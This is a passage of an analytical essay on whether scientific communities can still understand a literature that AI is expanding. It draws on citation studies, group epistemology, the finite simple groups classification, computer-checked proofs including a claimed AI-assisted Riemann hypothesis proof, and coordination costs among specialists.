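Avasthi (2026) objects to the principle of the cap. She argues that arXiv lets its volunteers' available time set the pace at which work enters the scientific record, when that pace should depend on how much science people are doing. This fairly describes the cap's purpose, although October's record suggests that the cap has not yet held down the total. Moderators sort papers and don't need to understand them as a specialist would. The delays therefore show that arXiv has too few people to sort its submissions, but they are weak evidence of how many worthwhile papers find a reader.

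### More hypotheses than tests

Scientists who save time with AI mostly spend it on doing more research rather than studying other people's results. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain for *AI in Science* (2026). Those who reported a net time saving averaged just under seven hours a week, according to Campus Technology's *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs* (2026).

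About 41 percent of the scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25 percent said it had shrunk. For 44 percent, the main bottleneck had moved to later stages of research, such as running experiments and collecting data. In *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, Codreanu told Hall that 46 percent of those who save time spend more than a quarter of it checking what the AI produced. For someone in this group who saves seven hours a week, that is more than an hour and three quarters.

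The survey relied on online panels, which may attract people who use AI a lot, and the answers are the scientists' own impressions. Codreanu told Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, that he and his colleagues did not examine how good the waiting hypotheses were. A longer list of ideas can be an advantage, because a laboratory that can run only ten experiments would rather choose from 100 good ideas than from 12.

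Untested hypotheses are also not yet verified results, so a backlog of them does not lower the understood share. The survey is relevant here mainly for its evidence on how people use the time they save. If they put that time into more research and more checking, AI raises output without giving experts more hours to study it.

Scientists may still learn more in each hour. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, studied over half a million scientific messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. Reading and writing made up more than half of the average scientist's messages. So scientists use AI to get through the literature, but we can't tell from a count of messages whether they understand more of it.

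### Where attention goes in large fields

When a field publishes more than its members can read, they have to choose what to read. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, analyzed 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects to study these choices. As a field grew, a larger share of its citations went to papers that were already famous. The list of its most-cited papers changed less from year to year, and new papers became less likely ever to join it.

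Electrical and electronic engineering gives an idea of the size of the effect.

| Papers published a year | Citations to the top 0.1% of papers | Citations to the top 1% | Citations to the bottom half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.5% | 8.6% | 43.7% |
| 50,000 | 3.5% | 11.9% | just over 20% |
| 100,000 | 5.7% | 16.7% | just over 20% |

Chu and Evans attribute this to overload. Readers with too many new papers to assess fall back on well-known ones, and new ideas arrive too quickly for any of them to gain a following.

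If citations reflect what people study, this weakens the division of labor, which requires experts to study different things. In the first section's example, 100 experts could each learn ten results a year, so they could cover 500 results with two experts on each. Suppose they spend half of that learning on the same ten famous results. Then 50 experts understand each of those ten, and the other half covers 250 more results. The field now understands 260 results a year instead of 500, although everyone works as hard as before.

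However, citations are an imperfect measure of which papers researchers study. Researchers often cite a famous paper out of habit, without rereading it, and they read many papers they never cite. Search engines also began ranking papers by citation count during the same decades that fields grew, which could concentrate citations even if nobody felt overloaded. And the data end in 2014, so they only show how people respond to growth in human-written papers. I think the pattern is good evidence that attention becomes more concentrated as fields grow, and weaker evidence that understanding does.

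### Telling harmless overflow from lost understanding

No one has ever needed to read everything. A surgeon who ignores 99 percent of the medical literature may still be reading the papers that matter, and if arXiv's moderators are right about thin papers, much of the recent growth could go unread with little loss.

A group can also keep up with new research even if none of its members does so individually. When mpox, a viral disease, spread internationally in 2022, one team searched the new literature twice a week. By mid-December it had found 2,271 items, according to *Methods for conducting a living evidence profile on mpox*. It excluded 1,600 of them because they were not about mpox or did not report original research, and its summary eventually drew on 496 studies. Health officials could follow the field by reading the summary instead of the studies. The method suited a narrow subject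 that produced a few dozen relevant studies a week, and it would be much harder to apply to all of medicine.

Unread research can also do harm. Clarke (2004), in *Doing New Research?*, argued that nobody should begin a new study without systematically reviewing the earlier ones. Fergusson and colleagues (2005) collected 64 randomized trials of aprotinin, a drug that reduces bleeding during heart surgery. By 1992, the first 12 trials had together established that patients who received it needed fewer transfusions. Researchers ran 52 more, and the typical one cited only a fifth of the trials before it. Patients in the comparison groups of these later trials went without a drug already known to reduce transfusions.

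The aprotinin case would not show up in a simple count of understood results. Each trial had authors who could explain it, so every result was arguably understood, but few people seem to have noticed what the trials showed together.

Counts of papers cannot distinguish such a case from harmless overflow, and neither can counts of reading hours. Other evidence could.

| What to examine | If the overflow is harmless | If the field is losing understanding |
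|---|---|---|
| A random sample of little-read papers | Experts who study them find few that would have changed anyone's work | Experts find many |
| New studies of settled questions | Most are deliberate replications | Many come from people who did not know the answer existed |
| Results that later work depends on | Several people can explain each one | Nobody can explain many of them |
| Serious errors | Someone finds them before others build on them | They surface after years of use |

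I would give the most weight to the results that other work depends on. *Managing Verification Debt* makes a similar distinction for unchecked AI output. A speculative idea does no harm while everyone treats it as provisional, but it becomes a liability once a later claim or decision rests on it. A field likewise loses little if nobody understands an unused result, but if engineers design bridges with that result, somebody should be able to say under what conditions it fails.

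A survey could measure this directly. Researchers would draw 100 verified results at random from those that later work relies on and, for each one, look for two people who can explain it, defend it against objections and say how to extend it. If they found such people for 60 of the results, the understood share of results in use would be about 60 percent, give or take ten percentage points. Researchers could repeat the survey every few years to see whether the share was falling, although samples of 100 would clearly show only a large drop.

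The interviewers would have to test people's explanations, since experts may overestimate how well they understand a paper they once read. They would also need to count machine-made results separately, because those may have no author to call.

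## Understanding held by a group of specialists

Searching for two people who can each explain a result only works if one person can understand the whole explanation, which is often not possible in particle physics. *Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig, 1985) describes an experiment on short-lived particles whose report had 99 authors. Preparing the equipment and collecting the data each took about 50 person-years. Five groups shared the analysis, and the one that handled about a third of the data spent about 60 person-years on it. If the others worked at the same pace, the whole experiment took about 280 person-years, or seven 40-year careers.

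One of the 99 authors told the philosopher Hardwig how they did the work. Many of them would not know how the team had arrived at a given number in the report. All of them were experimentalists, so none could have made the changes to theory that the result might require. Most theorists could not have run the experiment, and neither group could have built the equipment.

### Relying on what other people know

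Hardwig argues that a person can rationally believe a claim without evidence for it if she has good reasons to think that someone else has that evidence. Science depends on chains of such trust. Suppose a chemist knows that a compound blocks a certain enzyme. A physiologist who knows what the enzyme does takes the chemist's word and concludes that the compound lowers blood pressure. A toxicologist knows that the compound is safe. A doctor trusts both the physiologist and the toxicologist and concludes that patients should take it, although nobody in the chain has all the evidence.

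Hardwig gives two answers to the question of who knows that patients should take the compound, and leaves the choice to the reader. The first is that the doctor knows it "vicariously", without having the evidence and perhaps without fully understanding it. The second is that only the community knows it, so the doctor may say "we know" but not "I know". The second answer keeps the traditional requirement that whoever knows something must understand it, and only this answer could help specialists keep up with a growing literature. Vicarious knowledge does not add to the understood share, because a person can have vicarious knowledge of a proof that no one can explain.

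Hardwig also holds that a chain of trust must end with someone who has the evidence. That condition matters more when machines produce results, because an AI system can take over a task without anyone keeping the understanding that people needed to do it. Heidari and Mohseni accept dependence on human experts because someone still has the understanding, and others can question that person and hold them to account. Few physicists can derive the results their instruments rely on, but when physicists stopped doing such work, the understanding usually passed to toolmakers and other specialists.

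### What it takes for a group to understand

The simplest definition is that a group understands something if most of its members do. Boyd (2019), in *Group Understanding*, calls this the deflationary account. Under this definition, specialization could not raise the share of results the group understands. If half of all experts had to understand each result, and each expert could absorb ten results a year, the community could understand at most 20 new results a year, whether it had a hundred members or a million.

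Boyd's own objection is that a group can fail to understand something even if every member understands it to some degree. He imagines two historians who each know one real cause of the fall of Rome. Each rejects the other's explanation, so together they cannot give a consistent account. Judging a group's understanding by what most members accept can also give contradictory answers. Suppose an explanation rests on two reasons. In a group of three, one member accepts only the first reason, another accepts only the second, and the third accepts both. A majority accepts each reason, but only one member accepts the whole explanation.

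Boyd prefers an inflationary account, in which a group's understanding does not depend solely on whether its members understand. The difficulty is that understanding seems to require someone to *grasp* how a claim relates to the reasons for it, and it is unclear how a group could do that if no member does. Boyd calls this the problem of distributed grasping, and it is why Heidari and Mohseni insist that actual people jointly do the grasping.

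Boyd's solution requires that the claim and the reasons for it be represented somewhere in the group, and that the members rely on one another, knowing they share a goal none of them could reach alone. In a large laboratory, people may rely on their own team, and teams may rely on each other. Boyd compares this to several people pulling a man out of a river with a rope that none of them could hold alone.

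Malfatti (2022) goes further in *Understanding phenomena* and argues that a group can understand something that none of its members understands. She imagines science teachers who privately deny that people cause climate change but agree, as a group, to teach the accepted theory. They can explain it, apply it and answer new questions with it. In her view, the group understands climate change because it is committed to the theory, but the individual teachers do not, because they reject it. The teachers lack belief, but each of them can explain the theory, so the example does not show that a group can understand something no member can explain.

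Ludwig, in *Is Distributed Cognition Group Level Cognition?*, rejects arguments that infer a group mind from successful group work. He argues that when people solve a problem together, there need not be any agent beyond the individuals themselves. Whether or not he is right, the understood share depends on whether the people, between them, can explain the result, defend it and build on it.

### Who grasps how the parts fit

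Boyd compares two car repair shops with equally good specialists, who trust and talk to each other only in the first shop. A car arrives with a noise caused by faulty brakes combined with poor alignment. Both shops get rid of the noise, but only the first can tell the owner what caused it. A third case is a mechanic who knows everything.

| Who grasps what | In the repair shop | Can the group explain the noise? |
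|---|---|---|
| One person grasps the whole | One mechanic knows both brakes and alignment | Yes, even if the other mechanics leave |
| Specialists grasp the parts, and someone grasps how they fit | The brake and alignment specialists compare notes, and one of them sees that the faults interact | Yes, as long as these people stay |
| Specialists grasp the parts, and nobody grasps how they fit | Each specialist repairs one fault and sends the car on | No, although they can explain each repair |

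A car repair shop whose specialists don't talk to each other is like a community that has verified a result but doesn't understand it. The repair works, and for each step, someone there can explain it. But nobody can tell the car's owner whether the noise will return when the alignment slips again.

An *integrator*, a person who grasps how the parts fit together, does not need to master every part. She needs to know what each part uses from the others, what it supplies to them, and whom to ask when something looks wrong. The division of labor is efficient because nobody has to learn all the parts in full. It also complicates surveys of experts. Interviewers who looked only for people who grasp the whole could miss results that specialists and an integrator can explain together, while asking only about the parts could lead them to count results that nobody can explain as a whole. The classification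 of finite simple groups, a mathematical proof by about a hundred authors, raises both problems.

### How many experts each result needs

The 100 experts in the first section's example could cover 1,000 results a year with one expert per result, 500 with two, or 333 with three. Assigning more experts to each result lowers the chance that everyone who understands it will leave. If careers last 40 years, about 2.5 percent of experts leave each year, so the chance that a particular expert has left after ten years is 1 − 0.975¹⁰, or about 22 percent. The chance that two experts have both left is about 5 percent, and the chance that three have all left is about 1 percent.

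This protection does not increase the number of simple results that survive. The table assumes that experts leave independently and that nobody trains a replacement. Ten different specialists must each learn one part of a ten-part result, and the result survives only if every part still has at least one specialist who understands it.

| Experts per part | One-part results learned | Still explained after ten years | Ten-part results learned | Still explained after ten years |
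|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 776 | 100 | 8 |
| 2 | 500 | 475 | 50 | 30 |
| 3 | 333 | 330 | 33 | 30 |

If one person can explain a result, having one expert per result leaves the most results still understood, although nobody could then contest an expert's account. If a result has ten parts, having one expert per part works badly even if we count only how many results survive, because the chance that all ten specialists are still there after ten years is only 8 percent. Having two experts per part halves the number of results learned but leaves almost four times as many still understood after ten years.

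Training replacements makes losing a part much less likely. If two people understand a part and one leaves, the other can teach a newcomer. If the newcomer is ready within a year, the part is lost only when both experts leave in the same year, which would happen to fewer than one part in a hundred over a decade. But this teaching uses learning time that would otherwise go to new results. The more finely a community divides its explanations, the more of its capacity it must use to keep the ones it has.

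### The burden of knowledge

Specialists may have little choice about how finely they divide the work. Benjamin Jones, the economist who studied inventors' ages and teams (not the Jones of the Empty Planet), argues in *The burden of knowledge and the ‘death of the Renaissance man’* (2009) that growing knowledge forces each generation to specialize more than the last. In his model, a future inventor chooses how broad an area to master and must then learn everything in it up to the frontier. The amount she has to learn is therefore

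learning = breadth × depth,

where depth is how much people have already discovered in each part of the area. Breadth is valuable because it lets her develop more kinds of ideas without help. It is costly because she cannot invent anything while she is still studying.

Suppose an inventor has 45 years between the start of advanced training and retirement, and a typical invention draws on six subjects. If each subject takes a year to learn, she can master all six in six years and work alone for the remaining 39. Now suppose that new discoveries triple the time needed to learn each subject. Mastering all six would take 18 years and leave 27. If she still trains for only six years, she masters two subjects and needs two partners. She could also study three subjects for nine years and work with one partner.

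As knowledge deepens, people train longer, specialize more narrowly, or both, and narrower specialists need larger teams. Either way, each person can achieve less alone. Jones uses this to explain why productivity growth did not accelerate during the 20th century even though research effort grew enormously. It would also explain why doctorates have become longer and why academics collaborate more.

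Benjamin Jones tested the model on US patents from the last quarter of the 20th century. Inventors' average age at their first patent rose about 0.6 years per decade. The average number of inventors per patent grew about 17 percent per decade, which doubles team size in roughly 44 years. He measured specialization by how often inventors changed technical fields between consecutive patents. By that measure, specialization rose about 6 percent per decade.

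He also found that in fields where inventions built on more prior knowledge, inventors were more specialized and teams were larger, as the model predicts. Age at first patent hardly varied between fields, which is surprising if deeper knowledge takes longer to learn. He attributes this to people's choice of field. Fewer people would enter a field that required several more years of study for the same reward, so inventors in fields with deeper knowledge specialize more narrowly instead of studying longer.

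These trends fit the model, but they could have other causes. Email, cheaper travel, and a habit of crediting more people also make teams larger. A better test needs a sudden increase in knowledge that affects some fields more than others.

### What happened when Soviet mathematics arrived

The collapse of the Soviet Union made it possible to test whether the growth of knowledge leads researchers to work in larger teams. Soviet mathematicians had worked largely apart from Western ones and were much stronger in some subfields than in others. After 1990 their results reached the West all at once. Agrawal, Goldfarb and Teodoridis (2016), in *Understanding the Changing Structure of Scientific Inquiry*, found that research teams grew more in the subfields where the Soviets had been strongest. Email and changing habits of giving credit are unlikely to explain the difference, because they should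 have affected all of mathematics about equally. Sharing expensive laboratories is also an unlikely explanation, because theoretical mathematicians don't form teams for that reason. An earlier version of the study, *Does Knowledge Accumulation Increase the Returns to Collaboration?* (2013), also found that scholars in these subfields cited more Soviet work and became more specialized.

But Soviet mathematicians also moved to the United States. Borjas and Doran (2012) found that Americans whose research overlapped with theirs published less, wrote fewer outstanding papers, and more often moved to weaker institutions or stopped publishing. Teams may therefore have grown partly because mathematicians had new people to work with or because jobs were scarcer. The greater specialization and the citations to Soviet work still suggest the ideas mattered. Borjas and Doran also found no evidence that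 the newcomers greatly increased the total output of American mathematics.

Teodoridis, Bikard and Vakili, in *Creativity at the Knowledge Frontier*, used the same event to compare specialists with generalists. Generalists did better in subfields that changed slowly, where they could combine ideas from different areas, while specialists did better in fast-changing subfields because they could use the newest results. If that holds more widely, a rapid increase in machine-made results would reward specialists at a time when people who integrate knowledge across areas were becoming more necessary.

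Critics doubt that the burden has to grow. *Against the burden of knowledge* points out that a new theory can make old learning unnecessary. Astronomers who accepted Copernicus's model could improve it by replacing circular orbits with ellipses, without needing any of the older model's elaborate machinery. Such replacements happen, but many are incomplete. Physics students still learn Newton's mechanics as well as Einstein's. Jones's data also suggest that new theories did not offset the growing burden on inventors in the late 20th century.

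Gilliam calls the hypothesis "flimsy" from a historical perspective, but he defines it as the claim that scientific ideas get much harder to find. Jones's mechanism is one possible reason for that, but it could be real even if ideas were no harder to find overall, because better tools might offset the extra training.

### Splitting a field of 1,000 results

Narrower expertise also affects how many connections between results an expert can see. For example, a field might have 1,000 results, divided equally among experts who each learn ten a year. Any two results form a pair, so the field has 1,000 × 999 ÷ 2 = 499,500 pairs. An expert who has learned *k* results knows both results in *k* × (*k* − 1) ÷ 2 of these pairs.

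| Experts | Results each | Results covered after one year | Pairs within one mind once experts have learned everything | Share of all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 100 | 49,500 | 9.9% |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 4,500 | 0.9% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 0 | 0% |

Ten experts need ten years to cover the field, 100 need one year, and 1,000 need about five weeks. But each tenfold increase in the number of experts cuts the number of pairs of results that a single expert knows by at least nine tenths. Once the field is divided so finely that each expert knows only one result, every result is still covered, but no expert can connect two results without asking someone else.

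Most pairs of results don't matter, because most results are unrelated. Suppose instead that each result has meaningful links to ten others, which makes 5,000 links in all. If the experts divide the results at random, ten experts hold about 495 of the links and 100 experts hold about 45. But if the results form 100 clusters of ten, and each result has nine of its ten links inside its own cluster, then 100 experts who take one cluster each hold 4,500 of the links. The field can therefore specialize until each expert covers a single cluster and lose few links, but it loses them quickly if it divides the clusters further.

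The 1,000 experts also have time to spare. If each spent a full year learning ten results, the field could put ten people on every cluster, or it could give people different combinations that cut across clusters. If no two people learned the same pair, together they would hold 45,000 pairs. It is hard to make up for less breadth in each person by adding people, since ten experts who learned 100 results each would hold more pairs with a tenth of the total learning.

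The field would need at least 11,100 experts, each knowing ten results, for every pair of results to be known by at least one person, but only 100 to cover every result once. Doubling the number of results would double the number of experts needed to cover the results and quadruple the number needed to cover the pairs. The task is much easier if each new result brings only about ten meaningful links, because the number of links then only doubles when the number of results does. Even so, when 100 experts divide the clustered field, 500 of its 5,000 links run between different experts' clusters. To explain each of those links, at least two specialists have to talk to each other, or an integrator has to learn enough about both clusters.

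## Mathematical proofs too large for one person

Mathematics is a good test of whether a group can understand a result that none of its members understands alone, because a proof that misses even one case is incomplete. The best-known example is the classification of finite simple groups, to which more than a hundred mathematicians contributed. Probably none of them ever checked all of it.

### What the classification says

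A *group* is a collection of reversible operations in which doing any two in a row always gives an operation in the collection. Turning a clock hand by whole hours gives a group of 12 operations. This group breaks down into smaller groups of 2, 2 and 3 operations, much as 12 factors into 2 × 2 × 3. A *simple* group cannot be broken down this way. Clocks with a prime number of hours give simple groups. The 60 rotations of an icosahedron, a solid with 20 triangular faces, also form a simple group, even though 60 is not prime.

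Every finite group breaks down into a fixed list of simple groups, so mathematicians can often settle a question about all finite groups by checking the simple ones. The classification divides all finite simple groups into 18 infinite families and 26 exceptions. One family comes from adding hours on clocks with a prime number of hours, and another from the rearrangements of five or more objects that take an even number of swaps. The other 16 are related to the symmetries of geometric spaces. The largest exception, the Monster, has about 8 × 10⁵³ operations.

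The list of finite simple groups fits on a page, but proving that it is complete is hard. Mathematicians suppose that some simple group is missing and consider the smallest such group. Any simple group found by breaking down its smaller parts must then be on the list, which limits what the missing group can look like. They split the argument into many cases and show in each that the group is either on the list after all or cannot exist.

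### A hundred authors and a missing case

In 1963 Walter Feit and John Thompson took 255 pages to prove that every non-cyclic finite simple group has an even number of elements. In 1972 Daniel Gorenstein laid out a 16-step plan for completing the classification of finite simple groups, and specialists took up different steps. Gorenstein, Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon later estimated that the whole proof filled 10,000 to 15,000 journal pages in about 500 articles. Even at an optimistic one hour per page, a trained reader would need between five and a half and eight years of full-time work to study all of it.

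Gorenstein announced in the early 1980s that the proof was complete, but it lacked one of the main cases, the *quasithin* groups, which are small in a technical sense. Geoffrey Mason had written about 800 pages on them but had neither finished nor published the work. In a 2004 status report, Michael Aschbacher recalled that he would have called the classification a theorem around 1984 and often still did around 1994, although experts knew by then that a significant part of the proof had not been fully worked out.

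Aschbacher and Stephen Smith closed the gap in 2004 with two volumes totaling 1,221 pages. Four years later Solomon and Koichiro Harada filled a smaller gap, a case missing from the proof because of a miscalculation about one of the 26 exceptions.

For about 20 years, the group had both specialists and integrators but no proof. The integrators knew what result the proof needed from the quasithin case, but they wrongly believed that someone had proved it. Anyone who had relied on the final list was lucky that it turned out to be right.

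### Writing it down again

Gorenstein, Lyons and Solomon began a second-generation proof of the classification of finite simple groups in the 1980s. They could write a shorter proof because they already knew the final list of groups and could plan all the cases together. The first volume came out in 1994, two years after Gorenstein died, and the tenth in 2023. The finished proof should take about 5,000 pages, which would at least halve the reading time.

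The slow pace matters because the experts are aging. When *Scientific American* reported on the problem in 2015, Aschbacher, Lyons, Smith and Solomon were all in their late sixties or early seventies. Younger mathematicians had little reason to join a field whose main problem seemed solved, so few learned its methods. In 2011, the four men had published an outline of about 350 pages to guide readers through half of the original proof. Inna Capdeboscq also joined the second-generation project as a new author and worked on the ninth and tenth volumes.

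The previous section's arithmetic can be used to estimate how many people such a proof needs. Suppose it has 100 parts, each expert knows one part, and 2.5 percent of experts leave each year without training a successor. With one expert per part, the group has practically no chance of still knowing the whole proof after ten years. With five per part, the chance is about 95 percent, but that requires 500 specialists, several times as many people as wrote the classification. The project's members each learn many parts, so fewer people are needed. They also leave books that others could use to relearn the proof, though a newcomer would need years and might have nobody to ask.

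### Two hundred terabytes and one idea

Some enormous proofs need far fewer people. According to the four-color theorem, four colors are enough to color any flat map so that neighboring regions differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976. They supposed that some maps need five colors and showed that the smallest such map must contain at least one of nearly 2,000 arrangements of regions. A computer then spent more than 1,000 hours checking the arrangements and confirmed that none can occur in that smallest map, so no map needs five colors. In 1997 another team reduced the number of arrangements to 633.

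The Boolean Pythagorean triples problem is whether every whole number can be colored red or blue so that no three numbers of one color satisfy *a*² + *b*² = *c*², as 3, 4 and 5 do. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek proved that this is possible for the numbers up to 7,824 but not for those up to 7,825. There are more than 10²³⁰⁰ ways to color that many numbers. Symmetry and other shortcuts cut the search to just under a trillion possibilities, which 800 processors worked through in two days. The full record of the proof took up about 200 terabytes, or 67 billion pages at 3,000 characters a page.

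One person can understand the strategy of either proof and explain why the computation settles the question. Their many cases are alike, whereas the classification needs new ideas in case after case. A 15,000-page proof can therefore require dozens of specialists, while a 67-billion-page proof requires only one. That person still could not say why the coloring fails at 7,825 rather than some other number, except that the computer found no way to do it.

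Computer calculations can be hard for people to review. In 1998 Thomas Hales proved the Kepler conjecture, which says that no arrangement of equal balls is denser than the usual stack of oranges. His proof combined about 250 pages of text with large calculations. Twelve referees spent years reviewing it and reported that they were 99 percent certain it was correct, but they could not check every calculation. Hales then led a project that completed a computer-checked proof in 2014.

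In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) lists the four-color theorem and Feit and Thompson's theorem among those that people have formalized in this way. A team took six years to formalize the latter, working from two books in which other mathematicians had already simplified the argument. In all these cases, people understood the strategy before they translated the proof for the computer, so formal checking only had to replace the referees' search for errors. It would also have exposed the missing cases in the classification.

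### Eight hundred pages by nine people

In 2024 Dennis Gaitsgory, Sam Raskin and seven colleagues released a proof of the geometric Langlands conjecture. The proof filled more than 800 pages across five papers, with little for a computer to calculate. The conjecture matches certain elaborate geometric objects on a closed surface, such as the surface of a doughnut, with labels. These labels are like the frequencies engineers use when they split a sound into pure tones.

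The work comes to about 90 pages per author, not far from the 100 to 150 in the classification, but far fewer people had to fit their parts together. Gaitsgory and Raskin are authors of all five papers, so at least two people worked on every stage. Gaitsgory had spent about 30 years on the subject and had published an outline for one important case a decade earlier. Raskin had been his doctoral student, and Joakim Faergeman, another author, was Raskin's. So much of the knowledge passed between people who worked together for years.

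An outsider would have to learn more than the 800 pages, because the papers build on earlier research, including a two-volume book of nearly 1,000 pages by Gaitsgory and Nick Rozenblyum, another of the nine authors. The group is small, and specialists elsewhere may need years to learn enough to replace its members, but anyone who gets stuck can ask an author.

### Seventeen million lines

When Levent Alpöge found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude, its first readers had no paper, and he could answer only some of their questions. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) describes about 819,000 theorems and lemmas in 175,187 files with no comments. Alpöge wrote that he had not yet mastered large parts of the argument.

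Even so, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it within about a day. Two of the checking programs they used have been formally proved never to accept a false proof, provided that set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics, is sound. The programs checked a copy with no executable code, in case the original files held something malicious.

Checking by eye is much slower. On the same day as Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, who was trying to prove the same hypothesis without AI. According to Torres, the mathematician Brian Conrad had been reading it for months. Readers using AI models reported problems within about eight hours. The number theorist who blogs as Persiflage doubts that the draft will succeed, but gives such reports little weight because ChatGPT often raises serious objections to errors that are easy to fix.

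Conrad called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof one did not fully understand. Persiflage disagrees in *Initial Thoughts on RH* (2026), arguing that a proof could once exist only if its author understood it, that this is no longer true, and that throwing away a correct proof would help nobody. Persiflage compares Alpöge to someone who finds a book in a vast library and takes it off the shelf so that others can try to read it.

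A reader replied under the post that nobody understands the whole classification of finite simple groups either. Probably no single person does, but somebody wrote each article in it and could explain that article at the time. Large parts of Alpöge's Riemann proof had no such person at first. If a group understands a result when its members can explain it between them, mathematicians may have understood the classification, but they did not understand the Riemann proof on its first day.

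David Holmes, a mathematician quoted in Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, points out that an author traditionally had the idea, wrote the text, took responsibility for mistakes and could answer further questions. Checking a proof by computer makes it less important to have someone who takes responsibility for mistakes, but it doesn't provide anyone who can answer questions. Hexagon, a new server for mathematics papers, requires contributors to disclose how much of the text they understand. If they answer honestly, these disclosures could show how many new proofs have a person who can explain them.

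An AI system can also produce a proof that people come to understand. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts unpacked an OpenAI proof of a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. Tao's *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) ranks three AI-assisted results by how well people understand them so far. Two are about the equations of fluid flow. One of these has a readable proof, and the other has a paper whose strategy is broadly clear but which still needs to be written up properly. Tao ranked the third result, Alpöge's proof, last, although he expected that being able to talk to a human author would help mathematicians understand it.

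### What people can explain so far

The first two weeks produced several shorter versions.

| Date | Version | Length | Complete proof? |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 20 | Alpöge and Claude's Lean code | 17 million lines | Yes |
| November 22 | Michael Rubinstein's draft guide | 265 pages | No, it relies on 13 unproved statements |
| November 25 | Luke Sernau's Lean code, readable edition | 300,000 lines | Yes |
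| November 25 | Luke Sernau's Lean code, compact edition | 76,000 lines | Yes |
| December 2 | Olga Holtz's paper | Short | No, it leaves a key bound unproved |

Sernau, colleagues at Anthropic and Claude produced a compact edition with about 1/220 as many lines as the original. At one line a second, someone could read it in 21 hours, instead of the 590 working days the original would take. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that six checking programs accepted it after five hours. Sernau's team also published an edition four times as long as the compact one and called it readable, so the shortest text is apparently not the easiest to follow.

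The Riemann hypothesis says that all the points where the zeta function equals zero, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on a single line. The zeta function encodes the prime numbers. Bartosz Naskręcki's online atlas, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), divides the proof into 14 components and describes its route in three steps.

1. Show that a certain weighted count of primes stays below a ceiling over long stretches of numbers.
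2. Show that a zero to the right of the line would eventually push the count through that ceiling, so there are no such zeros.
3. Use the function's symmetry to rule out zeros on the left as well.

Most of the difficulty is in the first step. The atlas describes the other two steps as well understood, and a separate computer check verified them assuming the first step holds.

Neither account written for people proves that first step. Rubinstein's guide, which he wrote with three AI systems, derives the hypothesis from an upper limit on a weighted sum over primes and their powers, and traces that limit back to the 13 statements, none of which it proves outright. Holtz (2026) builds on the work of Alpöge, Sernau and Rubinstein to give a shorter derivation in *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*, but says that the paper does not derive the remaining arithmetic bound. People can therefore explain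 how the end of the proof works, but no published account yet explains its hardest part in full.

A readable account will also need its own check. Torres describes research by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found that the Lean proof accompanying an OpenAI result on fluid flow does not match the written one. A successful Lean check does not show that a paper on the same theorem is correct. Naskręcki's atlas reduces the risk of a mismatch by linking each step to the Lean code, so readers can see which part of the formal proof a sentence is supposed to describe.

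Two weeks is too short to judge whether mathematicians will come to understand the proof, since some of them have worked on the classification for decades. They are trying, and Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* describes hundreds of mathematicians crowding into a Cambridge lecture theater on December 1 to hear Thorne, a number theorist, talk about it.

If 100 mathematicians each spent half a year on the Riemann proof, understanding it would take 50 working years. Few results can attract so much effort. At that rate, understanding the results on the 372 problems that OpenAI's October manuscripts solved or advanced would take 18,600 working years. Most of those results are surely easier to understand than the Riemann proof, but they are also less famous, so fewer people will volunteer to study them.

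## What it costs specialists to work together

Specialists who study different results have to keep one another informed, which takes time away from studying. Twice as many specialists therefore usually understand less than twice as much. Frederick Brooks, who managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system in the 1960s, saw the same problem among programmers.

*The Mythical Man-Month* (Brooks, 1975) counts the pairs of people who may need to talk. A group of *n* people contains *n*(*n* − 1) ÷ 2 pairs. In the last column of the table, every pair is assumed to talk for ten minutes a week.

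| People | Pairs | Talking time per person each week |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 40 minutes |
| 50 | 1,225 | 8 hours |
| 500 | 124,750 | 83 hours |

Brooks meant the formula for work in which people have to coordinate each part separately with every other part. Cotton pickers don't need to talk, and most experts fall somewhere in between. In the earlier example of 100 experts who each studied one cluster of results, only 500 links ran between clusters, so at most 500 of the 4,950 pairs of experts had a reason to talk. A field ten times as large with the same structure would have ten times as many links, but no more per expert. The formula can also understate the coordination needed, because some problems require three or more people to meet.

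Sending everyone all the documents also takes up a lot of their time. In another chapter, *Why Did the Tower of Babel Fail?*, Brooks recalls that each OS/360 programmer had a full set of the project's papers. Within six months the set was five feet thick, and about 150 changed pages arrived every day. At two minutes a page, reading them would have taken five hours a day.

New colleagues also need training. Brooks imagines three programmers who should finish a job in four months but take two months to do the first quarter of it. Their manager adds two people, and one of the original three spends a month training them. The training uses up three person-months, and dividing the work again uses up more, so the project finishes about as late as it would have without the newcomers.

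### The best degree of specialization

Economists have put the benefits and costs of specialization into one formula. Becker and Murphy (1994), in *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge*, a chapter first published as an article in 1992, write the net output of each member of a team as

*y* = *B*(*H*, *n*) − *C*(*n*),

where *n* is the number of specialists, *H* is general knowledge, *B* is what each person produces and *C* is the cost of coordination per person. *B* rises with *n* because people get better at a task when they do fewer others. *C* rises because misunderstandings become more common and because people can more easily leave work to others. The best team size is the one at which another specialist would add as much to *C* as to *B*.

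For example, suppose that *B* is 10 × √*n* and *C* is 0.5 × *n*.

| | Best team size | Net output per person |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 50 |
| Knowledge doubles *B* for every team size | 400 | 200 |
| Coordination costs half as much | 400 | 100 |

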